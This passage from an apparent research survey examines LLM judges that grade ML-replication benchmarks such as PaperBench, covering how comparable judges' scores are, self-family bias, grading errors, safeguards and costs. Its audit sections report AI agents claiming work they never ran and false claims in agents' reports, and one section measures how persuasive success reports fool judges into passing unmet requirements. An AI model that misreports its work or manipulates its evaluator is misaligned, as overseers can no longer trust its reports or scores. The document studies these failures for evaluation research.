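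We need the number of items each judge passes to see how much swapping judges changes a score, because kappa gives little information about this. In the counts from *Neurodata Without Boredom*, replacing Claude Code with Codex as the judge raised the share of decisions rated faulty from 11% to 26% without a reference solution, and from 27% to 38% with one. Replacing one human evaluator with the other changed the share by less than half a percentage point.

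Verdicts varied much more in work on AI-written papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite results for AI-Researcher, a system that develops ideas, runs experiments and writes them up. The share of its papers judged comparable to the human original ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on the judge model. These percentages would fit 3 and 18 papers out of 22. We shouldn't expect swings of this size on PaperBench, because here the judge assesses a whole manuscript, and "comparable" leaves it much more freedom than a rubric requirement does.

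### Which PaperBench scores can be compared

The original PaperBench scores came from SimpleJudge with o3-mini, one of the five models whose JudgeEval results Starace and colleagues published. Many later scores come from other teams, which don't always name their judge. *ReproAgent* collects many published results for the Code-Dev variant and related settings, so it is a good place to check whether the judge is named.

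Its main result is a score of 73.7 for its own agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 73.5 for DeepCode, another agent built on the same model. The list of scores has the agent and usually the underlying model for each one, but no column for the judge. The paper warns that the rows differ in agent design, model, running time and reporting protocol. It says that the grading follows the Code-Dev protocol, which suggests SimpleJudge but doesn't establish which model SimpleJudge ran on. It refers readers to the appendix for the judge's provenance, but the appendix reports how many tokens the judge used on each paper without naming the judge. Two of the column headings there, "Claude judge" and "Gemini judge", refer to the agent runs that were graded, not to the judge.

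Those token counts also suggest that the judge may not have graded every run the same way. For the paper "LCA on the line", it used 25.3 million tokens to grade the Claude version of the agent and 18.6 million to grade a reduced Gemini version. It used only 0.6 million to grade the full Gemini version, although that repository had more files than the reduced one (22 against 18). *ReproAgent* sums the token records that could be recovered, so some records for this run may be missing. Alternatively, the judge may have graded this run differently, for example by reading much less of the code.

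The comparison with DeepCode wouldn't be decisive even with an identical judge. DeepCode's figure averages three runs per paper and *ReproAgent*'s comes from one run, so a gap of 0.2 points is well within the noise. The differences on individual papers can be much larger than the difference in averages. Each agent scores higher on ten of the 20 papers, and on one paper the gap is 22 points. Such gaps could come from the agents, from chance or from the judges, and we can't separate the three using the published figures.

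*ReproAgent*'s paper-by-paper comparison has another mismatch, unrelated to the judge, because it seems to put full-benchmark scores next to Code-Dev scores. It lists the original PaperBench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at an average of 19.8, close to the 21.0 that the agent scored on the full benchmark. The longer list has the same agent and model at 35.4, which is the official Code-Dev figure. Against 35.4, the new agent's advantage shrinks from 53.9 points to 38.3, and part of the remaining advantage comes from a newer model.

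Alibaba's Qwen team reports even higher scores. Its model card for Qwen3.8-Max lists a PaperBench score of 93.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (90.5), Claude Fable 5 (88.8), Claude Opus 4.8 (80.3) and its own predecessor Qwen3.7-Max (64.8). The row is labeled only "PaperBench", which could mean the full benchmark or Code-Dev, and the table doesn't list the judge. A secondary account names Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. If that is correct, the 93.0 comes from a judge with no published validation on PaperBench's requirements, and we can't tell how much of the 19-point lead over *ReproAgent*'s 73.7 is due to the agent.

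The next table sorts the published scores by the comparisons they allow.

| Scores | Source of the grades | Valid comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 43.3, the original Code-Dev results | SimpleJudge with o3-mini | with one another |
| 39.7, 25.6 and 21.6, *ReproAgent* on Gemini 3 Flash, complete and with parts removed | one team, judge not named | with one another, if the token records are merely incomplete |
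| 19.3, 20.6 and 30.5, three other agents on Gemini 3 Flash | a different team's report | with one another |
| 45.1 (PaperCoder), 49.2 (AutoP2C), 49.6 (AutoReproduce), 63.2 (Deep-Reproducer), 73.5 (DeepCode), 73.7 (*ReproAgent* on Claude) | each system's own report | only large gaps, and those with caution |
| 62.6 (RePro) | a different measure, which *ReproAgent* lists separately | none |
| 64.8 to 93.0, Qwen's model card | one table, judge not listed in it | with one another, if one judge graded all five |

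*ReproAgent* claims to beat the best other Gemini agent by about nine points (39.7 against 30.5), based on the second and third rows of this table. All of those agents used the same underlying model, but two teams did the grading. The finding that removing parts of the agent lowers its score is better supported, because one team ran and graded all three versions. The complete version also scored highest on all 20 papers, which an occasional judging error couldn't explain.

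A team could fix much of this with modest effort, because an attempt is a folder of files that anyone can grade again. *ReproAgent*'s code and experimental artifacts are public. If they include the generated repositories, another team could grade those with SimpleJudge running o3-mini and compare the results with the original scores. It could also grade some of the older attempts with a newer judge. Either would provide a common scale, which the published list lacks.

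### Does a judge favour its own family?

Judges and agents often come from the same company, and sometimes they are the same model. A judge might give higher grades to code and explanations in its own style. It might also make the same mistakes as the agent, which disguising the code's style wouldn't prevent. For example, if an agent misreads an ambiguous equation, a judge built on the same model may misread it in the same way and pass the incorrect code.

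A judge may give its own model family higher scores because that family's attempts are better, so higher scores alone don't show favouritism. To test for it, researchers need judges from two families to grade the same attempts from both families. The following numbers are invented.

| | Attempts by family A | Attempts by family B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 60% | 50% | +10 |
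| Judge from family B | 52% | 54% | −2 |

The two judges graded the same work, so any real difference in quality affects both rows equally. A judge's general harshness lowers both scores in its row, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The remaining 12-point gap, between +10 and −2, shows that the judges' preferences differ in the direction of their own families. Only expert labels can show whether judge A is unfair by 12 points and judge B is fair, the reverse is true, or both are slightly unfair.

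No published study of ML replication appears to have tested whether judges favor agents from their own company, although several groups have nearly all the data to do so. Lee and colleagues had judges from OpenAI and Anthropic grade the same 52 submissions, and their benchmark includes agents from both companies. They report how consistent the judges were, but not how each judge scored each company's agents. Raghavendra and colleagues compared judges with people on responses by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which both also served as judges, but they give a single agreement figure for both sets of responses combined.

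The available scores are mixed. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and the best agent. As an agent, it passed 98% of the integrity questions and 84% of the questions in the scientists' rubrics, compared with 90% and 80% for Claude Opus 5.5. It may simply be the best agent, but its lead is largest on integrity, where it had 11 honest submissions out of 15 and Claude had four. The two judges' consistency also differed on the integrity verdicts.

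Other results show no sign of favouritism. In Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark, only the scores for answers to codebase questions depend entirely on the judge, a Claude model. On those questions, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.3%, each running in its own company's software. With the same basic software for both, they scored 36.3% and 36.0%. In Falck and colleagues' study, the judge was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, but Claude scored about 2% higher on average on the test tasks than Codex with the same GPT-5.5. If the account of Qwen's judge is right, a Claude model also gave higher marks to Qwen's and OpenAI's models than to two Claude models.

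None of these comparisons rules out a bias of a few points, since the favoured family may have performed worse than its score suggests. Seo and colleagues' study is at greater risk of this bias because it used o3-mini as both coder and judge. In RECLAIM, the auditor is a Claude model and none of the four agents is, so own-family bias can't affect the order of the agents. Developers who grade their own models could get the same protection by choosing a judge from a company with no agent in the comparison and naming its exact version next to the score.

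## Audits of wrong grades: leniency and harshness

Repeated grading and judge swaps show that some grades are wrong, but not why. To find out why, researchers can examine the wrong grades, or plant known faults in work and see whether the judge detects them. Few studies of either kind concern ML replication, so much of the evidence comes from spreadsheets, short programming problems and software projects.

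### Planted faults that the judge found but didn't count

The most detailed planted-fault test uses PaperBench's papers, but not attempts to replicate them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ordinary research paper with a structured folder that holds and links a project's claims, experiments, code, raw results and dead ends. They built such a folder for each of 23 papers, 20 from PaperBench and three others.

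The Rigor Auditor is a judge agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code and reads a folder without executing any code. It lists the faults it finds, labels each by severity, and scores the folder from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as whether the experiments support the claims. The researchers planted five faults in each folder, 115 in total, and did not show the auditor the list. It found 95 of the planted faults.

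| Planted fault | Found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites a nonexistent experiment | 23 |
| A claim for an approach that the folder records as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| A main claim with no criteria for disproving it | 21 |
| An experiment linked to a nonexistent claim | 5 |

Liu and colleagues explain the last row by noting that the auditor goes through the folder claim by claim, so it rarely reaches an experiment that no claim mentions. A judge that works through a rubric is similarly likely to miss faults that no requirement covers.

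The auditor's scores reflected the faults much less well than its list did. In 22 of the 23 folders, it labelled the claim for a dead end as critical, its highest severity. The scoring guide then calls for a 1 or 2 on the affected aspect, but the auditor gave a 3 or 4 every time. Correcting a 4 to a 2 would lower the average of the six aspects by 0.33. In 17 of the 23 folders, the auditor also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold, although every folder contained five planted faults.

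Liu and colleagues conclude that language models should produce findings and that software should calculate the verdict from them. PaperBench already does this above the leaf level, where software calculates the Replication Score from the individual marks. SimpleJudge can still describe a fault in its explanation and then pass the leaf, but it can't raise the total above what the marks produce. Judges that choose an overall score, such as the one Seo and colleagues used for PaperCoder, have more room to give a higher score than their findings justify.

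The test counts the planted faults that the auditor found but not its false alarms, so an auditor that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The faults are also contradictions within the folder, which a careful reader can spot without knowing the subject. The 83% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the auditor would find a subtle bug in a loss function.

### Code that reads well but can't run

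*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) examined faults that nobody had planted. The study repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, on 421 short programming problems. For the two versions that had received extra training, the share of answers that were invalid Python rose from less than 1% in the original run to more than 60% in the repeat, mostly because of an unmatched closing bracket. The version without extra training was unaffected, and Fetanat could not establish what caused the change.

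The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, a larger model from 2024. It read each answer alongside a reference solution and marked it correct or incorrect without running it. For the more damaged of the two trained versions, it accepted 60.56% of the answers that Python could not parse, and so could not run, and 83.35% of the answers that did parse. More than half of the answers it accepted for this version could not be parsed.

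The study's main score estimates how often at least one of 128 answers to a problem succeeds.

| Check applied to the same answers | Untrained version | More damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| Judge, plus Python's syntax check | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| Running the code against tests | 44.18% | 28.27% |

According to the judge, the two versions are almost equally good. The syntax check puts them more than 30 points apart.

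A score that needs only one success in 128 answers hides more damage than a replication benchmark would, because a benchmark normally grades each attempt once. Going by Fetanat's figures, the judge accepted about 68% of single answers from the damaged version, and the syntax check would have cut this to about 28%. The bottom row of the table exaggerates the judge's leniency, because some problems never state the function name the tests expect. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the untrained version's score on that set of problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The syntax check doesn't have this weakness, and none of the 70,239 invalid answers passed the tests. Newer judges may also notice stray brackets more often than a 2024 model did.

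The study shows how a judge that only reads code can make mistakes. Such a judge may recognise the algorithm in a file without checking whether the program would start, and so miss an error as small as an extra bracket. Code Development leaves encourage this kind of reading. On the full PaperBench, an attempt whose script crashed would still lose its Execution and Result Match leaves, but on the Code-Dev variant this kind of fault could go unnoticed.

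### Descriptions taken for evidence

A judge can also give credit for work that an agent described but never did. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks of varying complexity, a second judge reviewed positive scores that fixed rules had flagged as suspicious. It checked each score against the record of what the agent had done and withdrew 143 that the record did not support. Most often, the agent had been stuck in a loop. In other cases, it had run out of time or produced text that apparently only resembled a tool call. The original judge had often mistaken plausible reasoning for completed work. The audit covered only positive scores, so it could not find harsh errors.

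*UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in long conversations, has a checklist for auditing its own grades. One item covers passes the judge gave "without a trustworthy executed test signal", and another covers cases where the judge replaced the official test command with its own. A judge that can run code may therefore still base a pass on a test that never ran properly.

Agents' reports are a weak basis for a grade even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a language-model judge checked papers written by AI research agents. It failed them on 52% of the items about whether the paper matched the code and 26% of the items about what the agent had run. Obvious misconduct was rare, with hard-coded values in 1% of items. Many of the faults were small, such as a paper that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The marks come from a language model rather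 than an expert, but the judge could find such faults only by comparing the text with the records.

Reviews of whole manuscripts are especially prone to this problem. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the automated review in MLReplicate accepted 10 of the 45 AI-written manuscripts, and that human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. They also cite an experiment by Schmidgall and colleagues in which language models gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8.

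Sometimes a judge finds real but incomplete evidence and stops looking too early. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes a judge that was checking a rule against repetitive tests. It passed the item after seeing some tests written in the compact form, but overlooked others that broke the rule. Many PaperBench leaves cover every model, dataset or setting in a table, so a judge could make the same mistake if it checks only two of six configurations and finds both correct.

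### Work that meets the requirement but fails

Judges also fail good work, for several reasons, though lenient errors get more attention. AUTOMAT's judge was slightly stricter than its experts, and the neuroscience judges given a reference solution were far stricter than their experts.

**Missing files.** SimpleJudge reads at most ten files, so in a large repository it can miss the relevant code and fail a requirement that the agent met. Leaving out files mainly makes grading too harsh, since it seldom makes an unmet requirement look met. The problem gets worse as repositories grow. One of ReproAgent's repositories had 22 files, so a judge limited to ten would leave out more than half of them. PaperBench does not report errors by cause, so it is unknown how many marks its attempts lose this way.

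A judge can grade less accurately when it marks many requirements in one call. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) tested this on attempts from JudgeEval, giving judges the complete files so that missing files were not a problem. Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reached a kappa of 0.60 with the expert labels when it marked all 116 requirements for one attempt in one call, and 0.79 when the requirements were divided among several calls. Giving the single call as large a budget as all the separate calls combined left kappa at 0.60, so the difficulty was the number of decisions, not a lack of computation.

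The judges erred mostly toward harshness. In a separate audit, overloaded judges had to state what evidence they had used for each mark. They wrongly failed 74% to 88% of the requirements that the attempts met, and almost never passed one that was unmet. They also reported leaving 73% to 84% of the requirements unchecked. A judge this harsh could not reach a kappa of 0.60, so the audited judges must have been weaker or more heavily loaded than the one in the main comparison. The audit still shows that an overloaded judge tends to answer "not met" for requirements it hasn't checked.

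SimpleJudge marks one leaf per call, so it avoids this fault. The experiments are also among the few that test judges newer than o3-mini against JudgeEval's labels. Their results can't be compared with SimpleJudge's F1 of 0.83 because they cover four attempts and use different instructions and a different measure.

A judge may accept only one of several valid ways to meet a requirement. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution, although that wording was not required. In replication, the equivalent would be to fail a correct training loop because it uses a different library from the one the judge expected.

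Programs that check answers can be even stricter. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-made spreadsheets that a program grades by comparing cells with a reference file. One task asked the agent to replace typed-in values with formulas. The agent linked a cell to another with the same value, 0.053, and the program failed the task because the reference file left the linked cell unchanged. Of 331 nearly complete spreadsheets, the program failed 42.6%, while a language-model judge with a good rubric failed 2.4%.

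Liu and colleagues compared 8,921 PaperBench requirements with the text of the papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them, and 37.3% of those for Code Development. Missing settings such as learning rates made up 26.2% of the gaps. An agent that chooses a sensible value can therefore fail a requirement because the original experiments used a different one. The comparison overstates the unfairness somewhat, since PaperBench's addenda fill some of the gaps.

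Liu and colleagues also tested whether supplying the missing details helps. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, agents that received the structured folders met 64.4% of requirements, weighted by difficulty, against 57.4% for agents that received the paper and its released code. The difference can't all be due to supplying the missing details, because the researchers built the folders partly from PaperBench's own rubrics, which indirectly showed those agents what PaperBench's experts considered important.

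### The judge's mistake or the rubric's?

When a paper omits a setting that the rubric requires, a judge that fails the agent is applying the rubric correctly. An expert grading the same leaf would probably fail it too, so the judge's F1 would not drop. JudgeEval therefore can't show whether the rubric is right, and neither can RECLAIM's regrade.

RubricCraft gives an idea of how much the rubric matters. Hasanbeig and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same 777 spreadsheets, made by three AI agents for 259 tasks, with two rubrics, keeping its instructions and tools the same. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the simpler rubric from the task description and the original file. The RubricCraft rubric came from a longer process, in which one model drafts a rubric, others test it against an attempt, and the system rewrites items that miss errors or punish valid solutions.

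| Result with the same judge | Simple rubric | RubricCraft rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong spreadsheets passed (of 312) | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Nearly complete spreadsheets failed (of 331) | 6.6% | 2.4% |

Changing only the rubric prevented about 41 of 133 wrong passes and also made the judge less harsh. A reader who saw only the first rubric's results might have blamed the judge for all 133. Part of the gain may come from the RubricCraft system's access to the differences between the reference solution and the original file. The writer of the simple rubric lacked that access, but a benchmark's designers would usually have it. Hasanbeig and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came with the first draft, before any repairs.

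Some of the 29.5% may not be errors, because the references were sometimes faulty. A spreadsheet counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference. AI reviewers audited 19 tasks whose rubrics the system had changed after comparing attempts from three model families, and judged the reference wrong in 11. These tasks already looked suspicious, so the rate across all tasks is probably much lower. The rubric changes sometimes made grading worse, for example by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

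A software example shows the opposite case, in which the judge is at fault. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that asked for a new default setting in Django, a web framework. Twelve of 14 systems made the same effective change to the settings as the reference solution, yet the judge's verdicts on those 12 differed. If the relevant code has the same effect and the requirement is the same, the rubric can't explain the difference. The study also notes that a rubric can demand a detail the task leaves open, but it doesn't establish how often either kind of error happens.

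For replication, the distinction determines which errors a comparison with expert labels can expose.

| Source of the wrong grade | Usual direction | Exposed by expert labels on the same rubric? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses a bug or accepts a description as evidence | lenient | yes |
| The judge doesn't see the relevant file or skips requirements | harsh | yes |
| The judge rejects an alternative that the rubric allows | harsh | yes |
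| The rubric omits something that matters | lenient | no |
| The rubric demands something that the paper never states | harsh | no |

The F1 of 0.72 for o3-mini on Code Development leaves therefore reflects only errors from the first three rows. Errors from the last two rows would be additional. PaperBench reduces them by having one of each paper's authors approve the rubric, but an author who knows the original code well may not notice that the paper omits a detail.

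### Safeguards and their measured effects

Designers have responded to these errors with several safeguards. Only some have a measured effect, and most of the measurements come from other tasks.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Measured effect | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check alongside the judge | passes for code that can't run | problems counted as solved fall from 96.4% to 66.5% | short programming problems |
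| Recalculating results before grading | judge lacks the actual values | wrong passes fall by about a third | spreadsheets |
| Fewer requirements per call | wrong fails from overload | kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.79 | one PaperBench attempt |
| Second judge for suspicious passes | passes without execution | 143 passes withdrawn | agent tasks |
| Treating the agent's report as unverified | credit for false claims | no controlled comparison | ML replication |
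| Calculating the verdict from findings | verdicts softer than findings | no controlled comparison | structured research folders, ML replication |

RECLAIM instructed its auditor to distrust the agents' reports. If the auditor had accepted them, the overall success rate would have been 32% instead of 18%, which shows how unreliable the reports are. The effect of the instruction is unknown, because nobody graded the same attempts without it. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, a reproduction challenge at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave its judge the same instruction, and its organisers rechecked every case in which an agent claimed to have disproved a paper.

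RECLAIM's software also lowers the score when the Rigor Auditor reports certain faults, much as Liu and colleagues recommend. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes surrounding a judge with fixed checks for reviews of legal documents and code quality, but its proposed judge is still untested. If one severe finding sets the score to zero, a single false alarm does too, so a rule that prevents lenient grades can also produce overly harsh ones. The Rigor Auditor's findings could safely determine a grade only if its false alarms were rare.

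The spreadsheet study gives the clearest measurement of how recomputing results affects grading. The agents had saved their files with formulas but without the calculated values, so the judge had to work out the numbers itself. When the researchers recalculated each file first, the same rubric passed 30% to 35% of one agent's wrong spreadsheets, compared with 43% to 52% without recalculation. The judge also changed its verdict about half as often between repeated gradings. PaperBench runs submitted code on a fresh machine for a similar purpose. Agentic judges go further when they recompute a metric from saved predictions.

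Checks outside the judge also help. Starace and colleagues used a separate program to search the agents' logs for forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, and reviewed its alerts by hand. They found 10 violations in 646 runs and set those scores to zero. In *UserSWE*, people read the records after each batch of runs and add new problems to the checklist, which takes about one working day per batch. An AI agent then applies the checklist. This is far less work than regrading every attempt, but it depends on someone noticing each new type of error.

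### Attempts designed to mislead the judge

Akinwande and colleagues partly answered Starace and colleagues' call for tests with attempts designed to fool a judge, using PaperBench's own expert labels. They left the work in four attempts unchanged and varied only an accompanying report that presented it as successful. For a judge running on Claude Opus 4.8 and marking many requirements at once, the share of unmet requirements that it passed then rose from 8% to 30% on one attempt and from 15% to 41% on another. A report claiming success can therefore lead an overloaded judge to pass requirements that it hasn't checked and would otherwise fail.

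Dividing the requirements among several calls reduced the false-pass rate on all four attempts. The rate fell from 30% to 4% on one attempt, but the average reduction across the four was only 9 points, which implies an average of about 3 points on the other three. On the attempt that had reached 41%, the rate must therefore have stayed above 30%, about twice its level without the misleading report. The abstract's claim that dividing the work removes the attacker's advantage is too strong for these results.

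For persuasive reports, the researchers also tried giving the judge a counterargument before it decided. They tested this on legal documents, again with Claude Opus 4.8. A misleading memo raised the false-pass rate from 33% to 51%. Giving the judge smaller groups of requirements lowered the rate to 40%, and adding an opposing argument for each requirement lowered it to 16%. But in a longer test, in which the memo's writer could respond to the judge's decisions, the judge given opposing arguments wrongly failed 24% to 31% of the requirements that the documents met.

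The PaperBench experiment probably overstates how well an agent could mislead a judge in practice, because the misleading reports argued that every requirement was met, whereas PaperBench hides the rubric from agents. The experiment also leaves out attempts with misleading code or recorded results. A judge would need to trace the results back to a real run to detect these attempts, and no published test has measured how often replication judges detect them.

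## Grading cost against accuracy

Akinwande and colleagues found that a judge grades more accurately when the software divides a rubric among several calls. Dividing the rubric also costs more, because every call has to include the paper and the agent's files. PaperBench divides it as finely as possible, with at least one call for each leaf requirement, and an average paper has about 416 leaves. Starace and colleagues published the resulting cost for each of the five judge models they tested on JudgeEval.

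### PaperBench's prices in 2025

The costs per paper below are token counts multiplied by OpenAI's public prices of March 21, 2025. For the expert, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The last column covers a full evaluation of one agent, which is three attempts at each of the 20 papers.

| Judge | F1 on JudgeEval | Cost per paper | Cost of 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
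| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $480 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $3,960 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $4,320 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $7,200 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $49,800 |
| Human expert | treated as 1.0 | $1,200 | $72,000 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini cost more than o3-mini and scored lower. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with o3-mini raised F1 by 0.24 for another $58 per paper. Replacing o3-mini with o1 raised it by only 0.01 for another $764.

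Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run by an o1 agent on one paper costs $400 in API fees, or $24,000 for 60 attempts. Grading with o3-mini adds about 16%. Grading with o1 would cost more than twice as much as producing the attempts.

Using o3-mini as the judge saves $764 per paper, which would pay for almost two more agent runs. That is probably a better use of the money, because agents' scores vary widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three attempts at a paper on choosing small training sets scored 0.128, 0.103 and 0.364, and Starace and colleagues recommend running each agent several times.

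### Why one paper takes 50 million tokens

With o3-mini, SimpleJudge used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per paper. AnotherWrapper's *o3-mini Pricing* (2026), a third-party page that cites OpenAI, lists the model at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. If those prices also applied in March 2025, the cost was

50 × $1.10 + 2 × $4.40 = $55.00 + $8.80 = $63.80

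This is close to the published $66, and rounding in the token counts could explain the gap. Input makes up 86% of the bill.

For each leaf, the judge reads about 120,000 tokens and writes about 4,800, which costs 16 cents. The input is large because SimpleJudge grades each leaf separately and resends the paper, the addendum and the selected files each time. It sends the paper twice if the model first has to rank the files. SimpleJudge leaves only 10,000 tokens of o3-mini's 200,000-token context window free, so one grading call on a large repository can use up to 190,000. At this rate, grading would cost $11 for the smallest rubric (69 leaves) and about $310 for the largest (1,963 leaves).

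Much of this text is the same from one leaf to the next. Model providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, a discount called prompt caching. SimpleJudge's prompt suits this fairly well because the paper comes near the start and the leaf requirement near the end. But the discount stops at the first difference between two prompts, so it would cover the agent's files only when the judge receives the same files in the same order. Starace and colleagues don't mention caching in their cost estimate.

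Caching can cut costs substantially when a model rereads the same material. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, an agent explored a code repository and wrote a rubric for a programming task. The median cost was $0.25 per rubric with caching and would have been $1.16 without it.

### The same work at current prices

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Grading one paper with it would cost $120 if it used as many tokens as o3-mini did. The table gives the same calculation for the other three models on that price list.

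| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per paper | Cost of 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6 | $360 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $60 | $3,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $120 | $7,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $600 | $36,000 |

These figures leave out GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% discount on cached input. If four-fifths of the input came from the cache, the cost per paper would fall from $120 to about $44, plus a small surcharge for storing the text.

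Token counts would also change with the model, partly because models differ in how much they reason before answering. SimpleJudge fills whatever context window it gets, so a model with a larger window would read more of a big repository at a higher cost, and perhaps miss fewer files. Accuracy is less certain than cost. GPT-6 Luna would cost less than GPT-4o-mini did in 2025, but it has no published JudgeEval result, so we can't tell whether its accuracy would be closer to GPT-4o-mini's or o3-mini's.

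### Grading only the code

Switching to the Code-Dev variant cut the cost of grading with o3-mini from $66 to $10 per paper. The variant keeps 44% of the leaves, which explains part of the saving. The cost per leaf also fell, from 16 cents to about 5, perhaps because the judge no longer reads long execution logs.

Code-Dev also lowers the agent's cost. It needs no graphics processor, and Starace and colleagues expect runs to take half as long, which would reduce the cost to about $200 per paper. A full evaluation of 60 attempts would then cost $12,600 instead of $27,960.

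The savings come at a price in validity. The correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions means that its Code-Dev scores account for only 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in its full scores. Starace and colleagues also fitted a line to these results:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The line converts o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4% to 24.5%, and o1's actual average on the full benchmark was 24.4%. A fitted line should get the average about right, but because the correlation is weak, scores on individual papers can be far from it. The line also describes only o1, and another agent might be better or worse at getting its code to run. It would convert ReproAgent's Code-Dev score of 73.7 to 38%, but a Code-Dev score that high is far above o1's average.

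Code-Dev is therefore useful for tracking progress in writing code, but a poor substitute for a test of replication.

### Merging branches of the rubric

Starace and colleagues also tried reducing the number of grading decisions while keeping all three types of leaf. They "pruned" the rubric tree at a chosen depth by joining the text of all the requirements in each branch below that depth into one item. The judge then scored each branch between 0 and 1 instead of marking each leaf as met or not met.

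Starace and colleagues report results for one attempt, "rice/0", which o3-mini graded three times at each depth. Pruning the rubric at depth 3 made grading ten times cheaper, and the Replication Score stayed close to the one from the full rubric. The same saving on an average paper would reduce the cost to about $7. Most of the saving must come from sending the paper and the files fewer times, since input makes up most of the cost, though Starace and colleagues attribute it to shorter output.

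A judge can reach a similar total while grading the branches incorrectly. Suppose an expert would give two equally weighted branches 0.25 each. A judge that gives them 0.50 and 0 gets the right total, even though both branch scores are wrong. Researchers also can't compare branch scores directly with JudgeEval's yes-or-no labels, so they lose the main way of checking the judge. Starace and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they saw unsatisfactory performance in other cases.

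### Several requirements per call

A less drastic change is to keep every leaf but ask the judge about several at once. Grading five leaves per call would cut the input for an average paper to about a fifth and o3-mini's cost from $64 to roughly $20.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* measured how this affects accuracy, using human labels for research reports and for records of coding agents' work. The researchers tested six judge models on a fifth of their benchmark, RuVerBench. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-pass rate and the share of unmet requirements that the judge correctly fails. Guessing scores 50. The table gives the coding results for four of the judges.

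| Judge | Score on all coding items, one per call | Change with 2 per call | With 3 | With 4 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

A loss of 30 points leaves these judges close to guessing. On research reports, no judge lost more than 6.5 points, and one improved slightly. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400, so a likely explanation is that judges struggle to look for several things at once in long material. PaperBench uses about 120,000 input tokens per leaf, which is closer to the length of the coding records.

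The individual figures are rough. Only 17% of the coding requirements in RuVerBench are unmet, so the subset probably has about 29 unmet requirements, spread over four categories that count equally. Changing the grade on one of them can move the overall score by about two points. But every model graded coding requirements less accurately with four or five per call, and Akinwande and colleagues found the same pattern with PaperBench's own expert labels.

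Caching is a safer way to save money than grading several leaves per call. With GPT-6.1 Sol, grading five leaves per call would cost about $40 per paper without caching, assuming the same amount of output. Grading one leaf per call would cost about $44 if four-fifths of the input came from the cache, and the judge would still make only one decision at a time.

### Voting and the wording of the prompt

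Some designers instead spend more and have the judge mark each requirement several times, then take the majority mark. If a single mark is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For a requirement that the judge gets right 80% of the time, three votes raise this to 90% and five to 94%. For one that it gets right 30% of the time, three votes lower it to 22% and five to 16%. Voting therefore improves accuracy only on requirements that the judge already marks correctly more than half the time.

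Voting produced modest gains in RuVerBench. On coding work, three votes raised the six judges' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and five votes raised them by at most 4.3. On research reports, the gains never exceeded 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker judges, scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one, because it usually gave the wrong answer on about a fifth of the coding requirements.

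Without caching, three votes with o3-mini would raise PaperBench's grading cost from $66 to $198 per paper, less than a quarter of what o1 costs. Falck and colleagues' judge also grades each Replica attempt three times, but this costs much less because each grading covers the whole attempt. One grading may be enough for comparing averages over many items. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on operating a computer, the judges' average F1 differed by at most 0.6% across three runs, so the researchers ran each judge once to save money.

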